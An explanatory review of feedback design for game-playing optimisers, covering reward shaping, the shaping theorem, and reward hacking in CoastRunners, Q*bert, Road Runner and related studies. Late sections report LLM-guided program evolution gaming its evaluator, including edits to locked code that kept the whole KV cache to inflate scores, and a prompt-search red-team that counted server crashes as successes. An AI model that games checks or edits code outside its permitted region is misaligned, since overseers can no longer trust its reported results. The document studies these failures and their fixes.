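However, the Pong test changed two things at once, and the rise from 7 to 21 is their combined effect. The better condition scored a longer stretch of play and also used staged feedback, in which the wording of the message depends on the score. Reporting the full-game score as a bare number would show how much the longer game contributed. The figures are also best scores, which depend more on luck than averages do.

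Ahmed and colleagues scored each controller over a whole episode, but the model probably read only a small part of it. Across six Atari games, they used 487,000 tokens in 120 calls, or about 4,060 per call. If that total includes the prompts, each call had far too little text to list every step of a game that lasts thousands of steps.

With so little room, it matters which steps the model looks at. The prompt tells the model to read the steps immediately before a death, because "that is where the policy chose wrong". This works for a missed ball in Pong, where the paddle was in the wrong place moments earlier. It would mislead the optimiser about the cannon at the edge of the screen, because the mistake was the earlier decision to move there, while the last few steps would suggest a fault in the dodging rule.

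### The Breakout agent that never missed

Weng's Breakout program, described in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, had a fault that an optimiser could not have found by studying only the deaths. Codex began by testing the controls and locating the ball and paddle in the console's memory. Its first working controller scored 99. A later version, which no longer offset the paddle to aim for tunnels, scored 387.

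That version could return the ball indefinitely, but it got stuck 45 points short of clearing the first wall. The ball kept following the same path and hit no new bricks. In a deterministic game, a policy without memory or randomness that meets exactly the same state twice will keep repeating whatever happened in between.

This agent would look excellent in a short record, because the paddle reaches every ball and the agent loses no lives. The reward is 0 at every step, but that is also normal for a healthy agent late in the game, when few bricks remain. Suppose a healthy agent hits a brick every 200 steps on average, at random times. Then 22% of its 300-step records would contain no reward, so one such record would be weak evidence of a fault. For 1,024-step records, the figure is only 0.6%.

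Weng notes that a human programmer might have kept improving the accuracy of the returns. Codex instead watched the video, read the last few dozen steps, and concluded that nothing was disturbing the ball's path. Those steps were a short excerpt, but they came from the end of a long game whose score had stopped rising.

Codex then made the program count the steps since its last reward. Once the count reached 1,024, the program aimed 12 pixels to one side of the predicted landing point, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side in turn, changing the shift every 256 steps. This made the ball hit a different part of the paddle and leave the loop, and Codex went on to make further repairs.

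| Score | What changed |
|---|---|
| 387 | The agent returns the ball reliably but gets stuck in a loop |
| 507 | The agent shifts its target after 1,024 steps without a reward |
| 839 | The paddle no longer runs too far ahead of fast balls low on the screen |
| 864 | The shift shrinks as the ball nears the paddle, and the agent allows for a delay in the paddle's movement |

The causes of the first two jumps are unusually clear. Weng published the settings that reproduce each score. The versions that scored 387 and 507 differ only in the loop-breaking rule, and the next pair differ only in how they handle fast balls. Each of these scores comes from one game with one random seed, whereas the final version scored 864 in all three of its games.

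The first repair had a side effect that made the last one necessary. When only a few bricks of the second wall remained, the shift could pull the paddle away from a ball that was about to land. Codex therefore made the program reduce the shift over the last 8 steps before contact. A record that ended before the first wall was cleared could not have shown this problem.

Codex later changed the same controller to read the screen image instead of the console's memory. The new version reached a score of 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns that these figures don't show how much play it takes to learn Breakout from images, because Codex had already found the strategy and only had to replace the code that located the objects.

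### When no reward arrives

The counter works in Breakout because an agent that is making progress keeps earning points. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can make progress for a long time without earning any. The player explores rooms full of traps, and the first reward comes from reaching a key. Every attempt that falls short scores 0, whether the player died at once or almost reached the key, so the optimiser can't rank these attempts by reward, even with a record of the whole game.

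Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a version in which each of 18 actions lasts 24 frames. Ten such actions were not enough to earn any reward, so they allowed 15, or six seconds of play. Their upper bound on the effective horizon is 8.2, which puts the play needed by GORP at up to

$$15^2 \times 18^{8.2} \approx 4 \times 10^{12} \text{ steps}.$$

One of Weng's searches reduced the player's distance to the key from 72 to 28, but the reward stayed at 0. Distance gave the search something to improve, but it is an unreliable measure of progress in this game. The player has to climb down and go round before climbing up to the key, so a position close to the key can be a dead end.

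A later, unattended Codex run did score 400 points. Its program ran 86 macro-actions, each a fixed sequence of joystick moves, over 1,769 steps with one random seed. The program followed this route essentially without reacting to the screen, so it found a reward without learning to play the game in general.

Go-Explore, an older method that Ecoffet and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, dealt with distant rewards by keeping an archive of states that the agent had reached. It returned the agent to one of these states to explore from there, so the agent did not have to rediscover the whole route each time it tried something new.

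### Judging a change by what follows

Saved states can also help an optimiser judge a change to a program. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) used them in Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds. The player gathers resources, makes equipment and fights through nine floors, and a game can last up to 100,000 actions. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took turns improving a program whose main goal was to reach the last floor.

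At first the agents received only results from whole episodes. The average return rose from 56 to 84 in four rounds and stayed there for six more. Only 0.29% of games reached the last floor. Gallego then changed the feedback in stages and later tested the saved versions on 2,048 new worlds.

| Latest form of feedback | Games reaching the last floor |
|---|---|
| Results of whole episodes | 0.29% |
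| Success rate on each floor | 10.45% |
| Play from saved states to the end of the game | 15.09% |
| The same, for goals that can span several floors | 30.18% |
| Further work on goals, the program's internal predictions and its modules | 50.49% |

The probability of reaching the last floor is the product of the probabilities of getting through the eight floors before it. If all eight were equally hard, an overall success rate of 0.29% would mean a 48% chance of getting through each one. If a change then raised the chance on the eighth floor from 48% to 60%, overall success would rise only from 0.29% to 0.36%. Detecting that difference by playing whole games would take roughly 100,000 games with each version. If both versions started from saved states at the beginning of the eighth floor, about 280 attempts with each would be enough.

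Testing one floor at a time brings back the problem of the short record, because a change can improve one floor and leave the agent worse off on the next. Gallego gives an example with two ways of completing a subgoal. One succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it has only a 20% chance of finishing the game. The other succeeds 80% of the time and leaves a 50% chance. Their values are

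$$0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40,$$

so the method that fails more often is worth more than twice as much. Gallego therefore restored a saved state, let the old and new programs play on from it, and compared how often each reached the last floor. The test begins close to the change but still counts its later consequences.

This problem was common. Across 15 candidate changes in one round, a change's effect on reaching the next stage had a rank correlation of −0.71 with its effect on reaching the last floor. Three changes to floors 3 and 4 raised arrivals at floor 5 by about eight percentage points without a clear gain at the end. Another change lowered arrivals at floor 3 by 1.85 points but raised arrivals at the last floor by 4.33. An optimiser that accepted whatever helped on the next floor would have kept the wrong changes.

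The feedback alone does not account for the whole rise from 0.29% to 50.49%. By the end, the coding agents had produced 11.8 million tokens of output, compared with 0.78 million when progress stalled. There was only one line of development, and Gallego chose each new form of feedback after studying the program's current weaknesses.

Control runs with matched budgets give a better idea of the effect. In one, an agent restarted from the stalled program and knew only that it should reach the last floor. It thought of measuring each floor separately without being prompted, but reached the last floor in just 1.46% of games, compared with 4.74% in the corresponding round of the main run. In another, an agent without the framework of goals spanning several floors reached 21.78%, compared with 28.08%. Both differences favour the structured feedback, but each control was a single run.

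In another control, an agent had the full system of goals and saved states but no starting program. It proposed 31 changes and adopted none, because no version reached the last floor and so every comparison tied at zero.

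## Can hints and intermediate rewards be added without changing the goal?

When every attempt scores zero, as in the last Craftax run, a designer can help the optimiser by rewarding progress as well as success, or by writing hints. But the optimiser may collect the rewards for progress without ever finishing the task.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early example of this problem. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward for the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

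In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions, where the agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent can then gain 1 point each time it steps forward and back, and can repeat this forever. If the designer also deducts 3 points for every step back, that step loses 4 points, so stepping forward and back loses 2 points overall, the same as under the original rewards.

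### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the game moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem guarantees that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

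The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. A closed loop ends in the state where it began, so the agent gets no net bonus from completing it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present the same idea as a test for designers: without discounting, the bonuses around any loop of states must add up to zero.

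If the potential is zero once the game is over, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy starts from the same state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount. The gaps between policies, and therefore their ranking, stay the same.

The guarantee has conditions:

- The potential must depend only on the state of the game.
- The potential must be zero when the game ends.
- Without discounting, every policy must eventually bring the game to an end.

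The Breakout agent that never serves the ball violates the last condition unless the software imposes a step limit. Reaching the limit then counts as the end of the episode, so the software has to set the potential to zero there too. Otherwise an agent can stop in a high-potential state and keep the bonus.

With discounting, an agent can earn a bonus by looping, but this gives looping no advantage over other policies. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and an agent waits in a state with potential −5, it earns $0.99 \times (-5) + 5 = 0.05$ per step. Waiting forever gives a discounted total bonus of $0.05 / 0.01 = 5$, the same as every other policy that starts from that state.

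Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe unless the designer knows more about the game. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Doubling every reward, for example, preserves them.

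### What makes a potential useful

A bonus that doesn't change the goal can still be useless, or even slow learning. The ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent can achieve from there. With this potential, a perfect move earns zero on average and a mistake loses points immediately, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But knowing these values would mean having already solved the game, so the designer has to estimate them.

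Klassen describes such an estimate for an agent that loses 1 point per step as it crosses a grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so the estimated potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Getting one square closer raises the potential by 1.25. On average, a step towards the goal then earns about $0.8 \times 1.25 - 1 = 0$, while a step that gets the agent no closer loses 1 point.

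The distance to the key in Montezuma's Revenge could serve as a potential in the same way. If the potential is minus the distance, an agent that cuts its distance from 72 to 28 earns 44 points and loses them if it returns to where it started, so it can't gain by pacing near the key. It can still walk into a dead end, because the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same but not that a learner will find it.

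The theorem implies that a potential doesn't help an optimiser that compares programs only by their total scores, because the bonus adds the same constant to every total. The Craftax programs that tied at zero would still have tied. Gradient-based methods can benefit because they can learn from the reward at each step. For optimisers that compare totals, a designer can instead rank programs by real score and use progress only to break ties, so that a program with a higher real score always wins.

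### One point for every returned ball

A Breakout agent has to learn to return the ball before it can do anything else, so a designer might give it 1 point per return. Weng's 387-point agent returned every ball but stopped hitting new bricks. An agent that clears both walls scores 864, which is 477 more. With the added reward, the stalled agent would earn a higher total once it had made 478 more returns than the agent that cleared the walls.

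Games can easily last long enough for this. *Learning Beyond Gradients* logs 27,000 steps for the 387-point trial, which is 540 returns if the ball takes 50 steps to go up and come back. Weng's image-reading version averaged about 2,000 steps per game, so suppose the better agent clears both walls in 2,000 steps, with 40 returns, and the game ends there.

| Agent | Steps | Brick points | Returns | Total with bonus |
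|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears both walls | 2,000 | 864 | 40 | 904 |
| Stalls | 4,000 | 387 | 80 | 467 |
| Stalls | 27,000 | 387 | 540 | 927 |

The stalled agent earns more reward over the full 27,000 steps, but the bonus looks harmless if the evaluation stops after 4,000, as it did for Kuang and colleagues. The Brown University slides describe a similar problem in robot football, where rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

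The bonus breaks the rule about loops because the agent has gained a point when the ball and paddle return to an earlier position. The designer could turn the bonus into a potential by adding a count of returns to the state and setting $\Phi$ equal to that count. Each return would still earn 1 point (with $\gamma = 1$), but the potential would have to drop to zero at the end of the game. The stalled agent would collect 540 points and then lose all 540 on the last step.

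A potential based on the paddle's position would teach the same skill with less delay. Let $\Phi$ be minus the distance in pixels between the paddle and the ball's predicted landing point, divided by 10. If the ball is due to land 50 pixels away, the potential is −5, and the agent earns 5 points by moving into place. When the ball next heads for a spot 50 pixels from the paddle, the agent loses those 5 points. The agent gets immediate feedback on each movement but can't accumulate points by repeating this cycle.

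### A robot that earns points without walking

Ahmed and colleagues found a similar problem with rewards that were already part of the task. Besides Atari games, they tested their method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a program controls the joints of simulated robots. A language model proposed quantities to calculate from the robot's posture and movement, and a random search found the numbers that convert these into joint commands. The model did not revise its proposals after seeing the results, so only the return guided the search.

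In the Humanoid task, a human-like robot earns points for moving forward and a survival bonus for every step it stays upright. Ahmed and colleagues report a controller that had a median return of 472.92 and ended 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The survival bonus contributed 512 points, so the rest of the reward must have come to roughly −39.

| Task | Survival bonus | Return | Distance moved forward |
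|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | yes | 472.92 | −0.44 m |
| Hopper | yes | 1,155.40 | 1.46 m |
| Walker2d | yes | 1,388.54 | 3.12 m |
| HalfCheetah | no | 3,958.95 | 212.55 m |
| Swimmer | no | 320.53 | 12.83 m |

The returns alone are misleading. The Humanoid controller went backwards but still outscored two methods that plan with a simulation written by a language model, which had returns of 299.2 and 153.9. In Hopper, the controller moved less than a metre and a half in 1,000 steps, but its return was five times that of a planner with access to the true simulator. Ahmed and colleagues point out this problem and explain that the high returns in HalfCheetah and Swimmer do reflect movement, because those tasks have no survival bonus.

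Unlike the reward for returning the ball in Breakout, the survival bonus does not necessarily reverse the goal. A Humanoid robot that walked forward while staying upright would get more reward than one that only stayed upright, and the planner with the true simulator reached 1,860.7. The search may have got stuck at a local optimum that the bonus made look better than it was. A better optimiser might well fix the Humanoid controller, but in the long Breakout game it would be more likely to find the stalling strategy.

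### Staged feedback as shaping in words

Nie and colleagues compare their staged feedback to reward shaping, because it lets the designer give advice that changes as the agent improves, without reviewing every game. These are the messages that Kuang and colleagues used, in shortened form:

| Game | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0 or less: position the paddle better to stop the opponent scoring | 1 to 18: the same advice, with the number of points still needed | 19 or more: the number of points still needed |
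| Breakout | 0: position the paddle better, return the ball and avoid losing lives | 1 to 299: the same advice, with the number of points still needed | 300 or more: make sure to return the ball, with the number of points still needed |
| Space Invaders | 500 or less: improve the strategy for shooting and dodging | 501 to 999: time shots better and avoid enemy fire | 1,000 or more: score even more |

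Most of these messages describe a fault and a remedy, but software chooses them from the score alone. Weng's stalled agent, with 387 points, would have received advice to make sure it returned the ball, which it was already doing every time. The thresholds are also a matter of judgement. In Space Invaders, Nie and colleagues lowered them to 100 and 300, so an agent with 400 points gets the high-score message in their version and the low-score message in the earlier one.

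The Breakout messages also contain a questionable target. The message at 320 points reads "only 30 points short of winning", and the one at 50 points gives the distance as 300. Both imply that 350 points win the game, which is less than half the maximum of 864. The equivalent Pong messages imply a target of 21, which is the best possible result.

Kuang and colleagues say they deliberately set the high-score threshold at 300 because the optimiser reads only short stretches of play, and a lower threshold keeps the advice relevant to those stretches. That is a reason to start praising the agent at 300, but it doesn't explain why the message gives 350 as the winning score.

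Their best Breakout agent scored 353, which suggests but doesn't show that the optimiser aimed for 350 and stopped there. The evaluation ended after about 4,000 steps, which may have cut the game short. The best agent also came from the last of the 20 rewrites, so more rewrites might have improved it further. DQN reached a similar score, 302, without receiving any messages. The rise from 7 to 21 in the Pong test isn't conclusive either, because the evaluation also became longer. A direct test would repeat the Breakout runs with 864 in the message, and again with no target.

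### Why the theorem does not cover text

The shaping theorem applies to numerical rewards that an agent adds up, so it does not cover written feedback. A message such as "Keep it up!" has no numerical value that a later message could cancel, and the messages have no total to compare with the score. The theorem also compares the policies that maximise one return with those that maximise another, whereas a language model reads the feedback and writes code that seems to follow from it.

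A message can even redefine the task. OptoPrime's default instruction is "Follow the feedback", so if the feedback gives 350 points as the winning score, the model has a reason to treat 350 as the goal. Whether it does depends on the model, which may have learned in training that Breakout scores go up to 864.

A text message is safer than a bonus in one respect, because it doesn't change any program's score. If the designer keeps the program with the highest real score, a Breakout agent that clears both walls will still beat the stalled one, whatever the message says. But the message influences which programs the model writes. If it suggests that the agent is 30 points from the end, the model may not write a rule for escaping loops, and the designer would then have no program with that rule to select.

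### Describing a failure without rewarding its opposite

Feedback can also include more information without prescribing a remedy or rewarding progress. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a separate study from the one on Craftax, tested this in two ten-player grid games in which all players run the same program. In Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes rivals. In Cleanup, apples grow back only if players keep a river clean, and a player loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. Both games are social dilemmas, in which behaviour that benefits one player can harm the group.

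A language model wrote a program and then revised it three times. In one condition, it saw the previous program and the average reward per player. In the other, it also saw four measurements:

- efficiency, the total reward per step;
- equality, how evenly the players share the reward;
- sustainability, how late in the game players are still collecting rewards;
- peace, how many players are still active rather than removed by a beam.

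Both conditions instructed the model to maximise the reward per player, and the prompt presented the measurements as information rather than as targets. Gallego ran each condition three times and evaluated every program with five random seeds. The table shows average efficiency.

| Game | Model | No revision | Reward only | Reward and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
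| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The measurements made almost no difference in Gathering but raised efficiency in Cleanup by 20% with Claude and 54% with Gemini. The size of the gain is uncertain because each condition had only three runs. Gemini's Cleanup results with and without the measurements overlapped considerably, ranging from 1.16 to 2.57 without them and from 1.44 to 3.49 with them.

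The efficiency figure can't have caused the improvement, because with ten players and 1,000 steps it is the average reward per player divided by 100, and the model already had that average. Any new information came from the other three measurements and the written definitions.

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to what he calls feedback aliasing, where different faults produce the same reward. In Cleanup, a low reward can mean that too few players are cleaning, so apples stop growing, or that too many are, so cleaning loses more reward than it gains. These faults need opposite remedies, and the extra measurements help tell them apart because too little cleaning lowers sustainability, while too much lowers equality. In Gathering, the reward alone is usually enough to show what to improve.

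The programs fit this explanation. In a Cleanup example written with the measurements, more players clean as pollution rises, while in one written without them, only four of the ten players ever clean, each at a fixed level of pollution. With Gemini, equality in Cleanup rose from 0.13 to 0.54 and efficiency rose too, so the model did not sacrifice reward for fairness. Gallego did not test a version that told the model to maximise the measurements, so the study can't show how much the neutral presentation mattered.

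Breakout scores have the same ambiguity. An agent may finish with 387 points because it has lost all its lives and needs to return the ball better, or because it is stuck in a loop that better returns won't fix. A message that gave the lives left and the steps since the agent last broke a brick would distinguish these cases. The reward need not depend on either number, and the message need not suggest a remedy.

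## What shortcuts have optimisers found in the score and the scoring code?

Even if a designer adds no bonuses, the reward can conflict with the goal. Game makers wrote their scoring rules for human players, who usually want to finish the race or see the next level regardless of the points. An optimiser is guided only by the points. If it also writes code, it can gain points by exploiting faults in the program that calculates the score.

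### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise by comparing two rewards. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is what the optimiser receives. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average return under the true reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include a pair, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

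$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. The bonus of one point per returned ball in Breakout fits this definition. Over 27,000 steps, the stalled agent collects more reward than the agent that clears both walls, but it scores fewer brick points.

If the evaluation stops after 4,000 steps, the proxy ranks the two agents correctly. But it is still hackable if agents can act at random, for example if one tosses a coin before each game to decide whether to clear both walls or do nothing.

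| Agent | Proxy (with bonus) | True return (bricks) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 452 | 432 |
| Stalls | 467 | 387 |
| Clears both walls | 904 | 864 |

Switching from the coin-tossing agent to the stalled one raises the proxy return by 15 points and lowers the true return by 45. Skalse and colleagues proved that such pairs of policies are almost unavoidable. If every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. If the set of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies always exist.

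This standard is strict because a single bad switch makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would stop there. In the table, an optimiser that kept raising the proxy would move past the stalled agent and end up clearing both walls, as the designer wanted. In the 27,000-step version, it would end up stalling. A designer therefore needs to know which policy scores highest on the proxy and which policies a limited search is likely to reach.

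### When the score is the goal

If the designer wants only the highest possible score, the proxy and the true reward are the same. No pair of policies can then satisfy both inequalities, so even a very odd high-scoring strategy is good play. Researchers who use Atari games as a benchmark often take this view, since they compare agents by score.

The reward used in training can still differ from the score. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained DQN with every positive reward clipped to 1 and every negative reward to −1, so that the same settings would work across games. In Breakout, the clipped reward counts the bricks broken. An agent that breaks seven blue bricks gets a reward of 7 and a score of 7, while one that breaks six red bricks gets a reward of 6 and a score of 42. The clipped reward is a hackable proxy for the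 score, but DQN still plays Breakout well with it because an agent that breaks nearly every brick does well on both measures.

Designers often discover that the score was only a proxy for their goal when they see a strategy they dislike. If they write down the goal beforehand, for example "finish the race" or "reach the highest level", their judgement of the strategy is less arbitrary and they have something to measure besides the score.

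### CoastRunners, Q\*bert and Road Runner

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress towards the finish. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon with three reappearing targets and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

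The designers had assumed a high score would mean a good race. A potential-based bonus for progress along the course would not have helped, because circling would still have been the better policy. The designer has to change the reward itself, for instance by rewarding each target only once or by giving most of the reward for finishing. Clark and Amodei also suggested learning from human demonstrations or having people rate the agent's play, and thought a little feedback of this kind might have stopped the circling.

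In Q\*bert, the player hops across a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and averages the variants that score best. In one of the two unusual strategies they found, the agent waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the trick.

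The other strategy used a bug. After completing the first level, the agent hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, the cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. The researchers could not explain why. The same network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games.

Luring the enemy off the edge is arguably clever play within the rules, while the blinking cubes are a programming fault. The optimiser selected networks by their total score, so it did not distinguish between the two. A bug worth a million points also distorts averages. If eight of 30 games earn a million and the rest earn nothing, the mean is about 267,000 and the median is zero. Neither figure alone would show that a minority of games earned all the points. A designer who wants agents to play the intended game can cap the points available on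 each level, or end the game when a level has clearly finished.

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seeds while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that let itself be killed late on the first level, then replayed part of that level for more points instead of moving on to the harder second one. This worked because losing a life costs no points and puts the bird back where there are more points to collect. If a skilled player could earn more on later levels, the agent was also stuck at a local optimum, which a better optimiser might have escaped. The CoastRunners agent had no higher-scoring alternative to circling.

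Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths by having a person watch the agent for about four hours and block actions that would lead to disaster. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. In Road Runner, this reduced the deaths on level 1 but did not eliminate them, because the agent reached situations that the classifier misjudged. Ending the training game at the first lost life would be simpler, because the agent could not replay the level after dying.

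### Do better optimisers exploit a wrong reward more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a faulty reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four environments: a highway simulation, a model of pandemic policy, a blood-glucose controller and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river and shoots at enemies. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of actions and the quality of observations.

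For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a certain level. In the highway simulation, for example, the agent controls some of the cars near an on-ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Less capable agents helped traffic merge, but more capable ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that traffic on the main road could flow freely.

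In a hypothetical example, ten cars share a road and the reward is their average speed. If all ten travel at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If one car stops and blocks the ramp while the other nine travel at 30, the average rises to 27, even though the stopped car never arrives.

Neither of the two faulty rewards for Riverraid produced this effect. The true objective was to score points while flying smoothly. One faulty reward gave smooth movement too little weight, and the other added a penalty for shooting. The study is therefore good evidence that capability can make a faulty reward more harmful, but it does not show this in an Atari game. The most useful lesson for game designers is that a trial with a weak optimiser can't establish that a reward is safe for a stronger one, because the damage can appear suddenly.

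### Dense rewards and the problem of counting hacks

If hacks come from gaps in the reward, more frequent rewards might close some of them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested this as part of a larger project, reported in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The paper's first version, from July 2025, covered 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. For the reward experiment, they built five more environments and made each reward dense (frequent) or sparse, well or badly aligned with the true objective, and simple or complex. They ran each of the eight combinations with 15 random seeds in each environment, for a total of 600 runs.

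| Change to the reward | Effect on the frequency of hacking |
|---|---|
| Well aligned instead of badly aligned | −0.312 |
| Dense instead of sparse | −0.187 |
| Complex instead of simple | +0.094 |

Dense rewards were associated with less hacking in the experiment, although the dense Breakout bonus for returned balls encouraged stalling. That bonus is also badly aligned with the goal, and alignment had a larger effect than density, which helps explain the exception. Dense rewards also helped more when they were well aligned, so the experiment does not support adding frequent rewards regardless of which behaviour they reward.

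The reliability of these figures depends on what the researchers counted as a hack. Their software combined six detectors for behaviour such as exploiting a loophole in the objective or tampering with the reward. Some compared the proxy reward with the true reward, which works only if the designer has specified a true reward. Others looked for unusual behaviour, such as improbable sequences of actions. These could flag an excellent but strange strategy, like bouncing the ball above the wall in Breakout. They could also exaggerate the benefit of dense rewards if sparse rewards make an agent's behaviour look stranger.

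Experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and found hacking in 21.3%, or about 459. The detectors caught about 375 of these (81.7% recall), missed about 84 and raised about 103 false alarms (78.4% precision). Only the detectors labelled the other 13,091 episodes, and Shihab and colleagues warn that statistics based on those labels are circular.

In the experts' sample, Atari games had the highest rate of hacking, at 28.7%, compared with 16.2% for the simulated robots of MuJoCo. The researchers attribute this to the small set of discrete actions in Atari games, but the two groups differ in many other ways. In most Atari experiments the reward is simply the score, so the rate also depends on what the experts thought the agent should do besides score points.

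The researchers revised and retitled the study in January 2026. The abstract now describes a different kind of detector, a stress test that changes features that shouldn't matter, such as formatting or quirks of the simulated physics, and checks whether the gain in score depended on them. The abstract keeps the 15 environments and the 2,156 labelled episodes, adds 1,200 labelled examples from language models, and mentions neither the 15,247 episodes nor the effect of dense rewards. Its precision and recall for reinforcement learning are identical to those the first version reported for its six detectors, so either the method changed less than its description suggests or the figures need checking. Until someone repeats the dense-reward experiment, it is weak evidence for how to design a game's reward.

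Both versions report that a combination of countermeasures reduced hacking by 54.6%. In the first version, performance also fell by 9.1%. The most effective single measure in that version was adversarial training, which cut hacking by 47.8%, followed by using several objectives instead of one, which cut it by 41.3%.

### When the optimiser writes the program

An optimiser that edits code can gain points from a fault in the evaluator without getting better at the task. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read in a KV cache, and the researchers wanted a program that saves memory by choosing which entries to discard. They used an evolutionary search in which another language model proposed edits to candidate programs. The search scored each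 candidate by how well the first model still handled tasks on long texts.

In one set of four runs, the programs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. Two of them scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 scored by a model with its full cache. An inspection showed that both had kept every entry. An edit had removed the step that cuts the list of entries to the permitted length, and the evaluator did not check the length.

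| Program | Original score | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Run 3, second version | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| Best existing method in the comparison | 70.6 | – |
| Full cache, nothing discarded | 95.7 | – |

The original scores showed an apparent lead of 25 points over the best existing method, but after the repair both programs scored below it. The language model may have removed the step by mistake. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so a fault that raises the score spreads whether it was accidental or deliberate.

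To fix this, the evaluator now checks each program's output before scoring it. A program that selects individual entries must return exactly the permitted number, with no duplicates and none from outside the text. The evaluator rejects as invalid any program that breaks these rules, because if it only gave the program a low score, the search could still learn from it or combine it with others.

A later, longer run cheated in the same way, this time by changing code that was supposed to be locked. Comments in the file marked the section that the language model could edit, and the function that selects entries was outside it. At edit 1,073, the search had a program that scored 90.7 without cheating. By edit 1,264, a program in which the model had rewritten the selection function to keep every entry ranked first with 95.6. Poudel and colleagues found that the standard prompt did not mention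 the markers and that the software did not reject edits outside the marked section.

The search then dropped the honest program. A designer who follows the earlier advice to store the best version will therefore store the cheat if "best" means the highest score. It's safer to store a series of versions and inspect any whose score jumps suddenly. To prevent the edit altogether, Poudel and colleagues propose making the software reject changes outside the marked region, stating the rule in the prompt, and having the evaluator check for programs that effectively do nothing.

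*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind, describes a similar gap in an evaluator. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the better ones, to design probes. These are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for test prompts that would get past the defences. In early runs of this search, some prompts crashed the server, and the scoring rule counted the missing response as a success. The researchers changed the rule to count it as a failure.

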